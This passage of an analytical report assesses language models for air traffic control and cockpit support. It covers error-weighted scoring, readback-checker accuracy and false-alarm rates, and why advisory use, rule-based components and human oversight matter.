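Ordinary scores also treat a wrong altitude like any other mistake. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious different errors would be, and turned the ratings into weights. Their score for one action is

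score = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of field i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got the field right and 0 if it did not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose an instruction has a callsign and an altitude, each with a weight of 1, and a condition with a weight of 0.5. A model that gets only the altitude wrong would score 0.6 on a weighted average but 0.01 on this measure. Across 200 outputs, the new score had a correlation of 0.68 with controllers' own ratings of acceptability, compared with 0.44 for F1. The researchers believe the method would transfer to other fields. A hospital would need clinicians to set the weights, and would have to measure the errors on its own notes.

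Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 8.0% of transmissions completely right before fine-tuning on the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 39.6%, and fine-tuning that put more weight on the critical fields raised it to 58.4%, close to the best result from a much larger model. This is good evidence that narrow training can improve accuracy.

Such a model could enter a controller's spoken instructions in the controller's own display. The controller knows what he or she has just said, and so is unusually well placed to spot a wrong level at once. But at today's measured accuracy, the controller might have to correct four entries in ten, and typing the instructions could be quicker.

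### Readback errors

Chang and colleagues also tested models on the readback checker's task. They built 1,000 readbacks, of which 300 were correct and 700 contained a planted error. Six untuned models judged 71% to 79% of them correctly, a weak result, because a program that always answered "faulty" would score 70%. These models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause their errors. After fine-tuning, three small models scored 93.0% to 94.6%.

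The best of them, Qwen3-4B, made 54 mistakes, some of which were presumably false alarms. Even if nine in ten were false alarms, it would have missed about one faulty readback in 130. In the earlier example, the checker had to miss no more than one in 600, even with the controller still listening. The fine-tuned models also understated the danger in 6% to 8% of all readbacks, which includes missing an error and rating a critical error as merely serious.

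The models were particularly weak on conditions. "Climb flight level three five zero after RIVER" and "climb flight level three five zero" share most of their words, but a pilot who leaves out the waypoint may climb too early. The planted errors also don't occur in the proportions that controllers hear on the radio. The researchers say nobody should use any of these models in air traffic control without further validation.

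Deng and colleagues compared their readback monitor with simpler software on 1,140 exchanges. Each method had to sort the exchanges into the monitor's four readback classes or label them "unknown".

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-written search patterns | 25.6% |
| Counting shared groups of characters | 26.0% |
| Language model (Qwen3-14B) with written instructions | 42.6% |
| The same model with similar exchanges as examples | 65.7% |
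| Small classifier | 87.0% |
| Classifier and a smaller language model (Qwen3-4B) | 88.1% |
| Classifier and Qwen3-14B | 91.1% |

An ordinary classifier alone therefore did far better than a language model alone. Adding the large model to the classifier was worthwhile because it raised the share of incorrect readbacks classified correctly from 72.4% to 91.0%, and these are the cases that matter most. Adding the smaller model helped very little, giving about 12 more correct answers than the classifier alone.

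The smaller model matters because warnings need to be fast. It took 3.17 seconds per exchange on average. Deng and colleagues compare this with an average of 4.7 seconds before an aircraft responds, which leaves about a second and a half for the controller to notice a warning and speak. Speech recognition would use up some of that time. A slightly late warning could still help if an aircraft has started to descend, because it takes time to reach the wrong level, but it would help less with a takeoff clearance. A classifier that runs once and writes no text should be much faster.

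The table is not a fair test of rule-based software. Nearly half of the exchanges were correct readbacks, so a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 48.0%, well above the hand-written patterns, which were clearly a poor fit for the data. A fairer comparison would use a program that engineers wrote for one sector's phraseology and that could abstain on anything it didn't recognise.

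The classifier takes less computation to run and less effort to test than a language model, but it wouldn't solve the certification problem either, because engineers can't trace its 97 million or so weights to requirements. Deng and colleagues use a rule-based program for one step, suggesting a corrected readback. The program takes the controller's instruction and moves the callsign to the end. The language model finds the callsign but doesn't write the correction.

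### Cockpit decision aids

A crew with a sick passenger or a failed engine must choose where to land, often with incomplete information. Many crews use a method called FOR-DEC, which takes them through the facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and a final check. Kairós Aeroespacial has built an AI system named after the method. It was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions at EASA's AI event in September 2026, where attendees voted on the medals, but being a finalist is not evidence of safety. According to Ryan, the system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company says the pilot still makes the decision. Ryan doesn't say whether the system uses a language model, and gives no performance results.

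The pilot's authority is again the main restriction, and it is weaker here than in engineering. A crew can check the options on the screen but may not notice one that is missing. If the system left out the nearest suitable airport, an accurate comparison of the others could still lead to a bad decision. Engineers could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program list every airport within range that has a long enough runway. The language model could then summarise the weather and notices for each airport but would be unable to remove any from the list. Much of the benefit might come from the list, which needs no language model.

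Developers would have to test crews and the system together. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes such a study, in which the German Aerospace Center assessed an assistant from the EU-funded JARVIS project in three phases of flight. The study looked at pilots' situational awareness, workload and decisions. A safety case would also need sessions in which the assistant was wrong or left something out, to see how often crews noticed.

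Abstention may also become harder for crews to handle over time. In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses of AI, and respondents worried about losing skills. A crew that has used an assistant for years may be out of practice when it returns no answer.

### Direct control

If a language model listened to the air traffic controller and set the aircraft's autopilot itself, engineers could limit it to valid levels, headings and speeds and make it fully deterministic. It could still choose a valid level that the controller never gave. If it got 99.9% of instructions right, and a flight received ten, it would carry out at least one incorrectly on about one flight in 100. The best system in Chang and colleagues' test got 61.4% of instructions completely right.

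Nobody would confirm the command, so a runtime monitor would have to catch the error. A monitor on the aircraft can reject a level that is below the terrain or beyond the aircraft's performance. It can't detect that the model chose 110 when the controller said 120, because both levels are safe unless another aircraft is there. To detect that, the monitor would need the instruction in digital form, and an aircraft that received it in that form wouldn't need a language model to interpret the speech. Some aircraft and control centres already exchange instructions as digital messages, so interpreting spoken instructions is a poor task for a language model even if the models become much more accurate.

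Letting the model abstain is also hardest here. If the pilots have to take over whenever it abstains, they have to follow every instruction as closely as they do now, and the system saves them little work.

### The readback checker: advisory use and sole use

Advisory use is defensible if controllers keep listening and the applicant claims only that the checker improves on present practice. In the earlier example, the controller alone missed one faulty readback in ten. If the checker also missed one in ten, independently of the controller, together they would miss one in 100. A test of 29 faulty readbacks without a miss is enough to support the checker's one-in-ten rate. The errors that controllers miss are probably harder to catch than average, so the real benefit would be smaller.

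False alarms could easily cancel this benefit. With 60 readbacks an hour, of which one in 100 is faulty, this checker would catch an error that the controller had missed about once every 18 hours. If it also flagged 5% of correct readbacks, it would raise three false alarms an hour, or 55 for every missed error it caught. To bring that ratio down to one, it could wrongly flag only about one correct readback in 1,100, a far lower rate than in any of the results above.

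A rule-based program could reduce the problem by judging every exchange it can fully interpret and passing the rest to the language model. If it handled 85% of traffic without false alarms, the model would see nine exchanges an hour, and the same 5% rate would produce a false alarm about every two hours. Engineers should test this combination against the program alone, and against the program with a small classifier, on the same radio recordings from the sector where they plan to use it. They should include the language model only if it catches more real errors for the same number of false alarms.

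Even a successful system should show only warnings, never an explicit approval. The centre should keep measuring how many errors controllers catch on their own, because the system's benefit depends on that number. No published result yet shows such a checker helping controllers on live traffic, so the first step would be shadow operations.

Controllers should not stop listening to readbacks and rely on the model alone. The tolerable miss rate would then fall to one in 6,000 at best, and the models measured so far seem to miss far more than that. Better models may come much closer to that rate, but they would still miss errors that speech recognition had hidden. When the checker returned "unclear", the case would go to a controller who hadn't heard the exchange. For levels, the autopilot comparison described earlier would be a better way to relieve controllers of this work.
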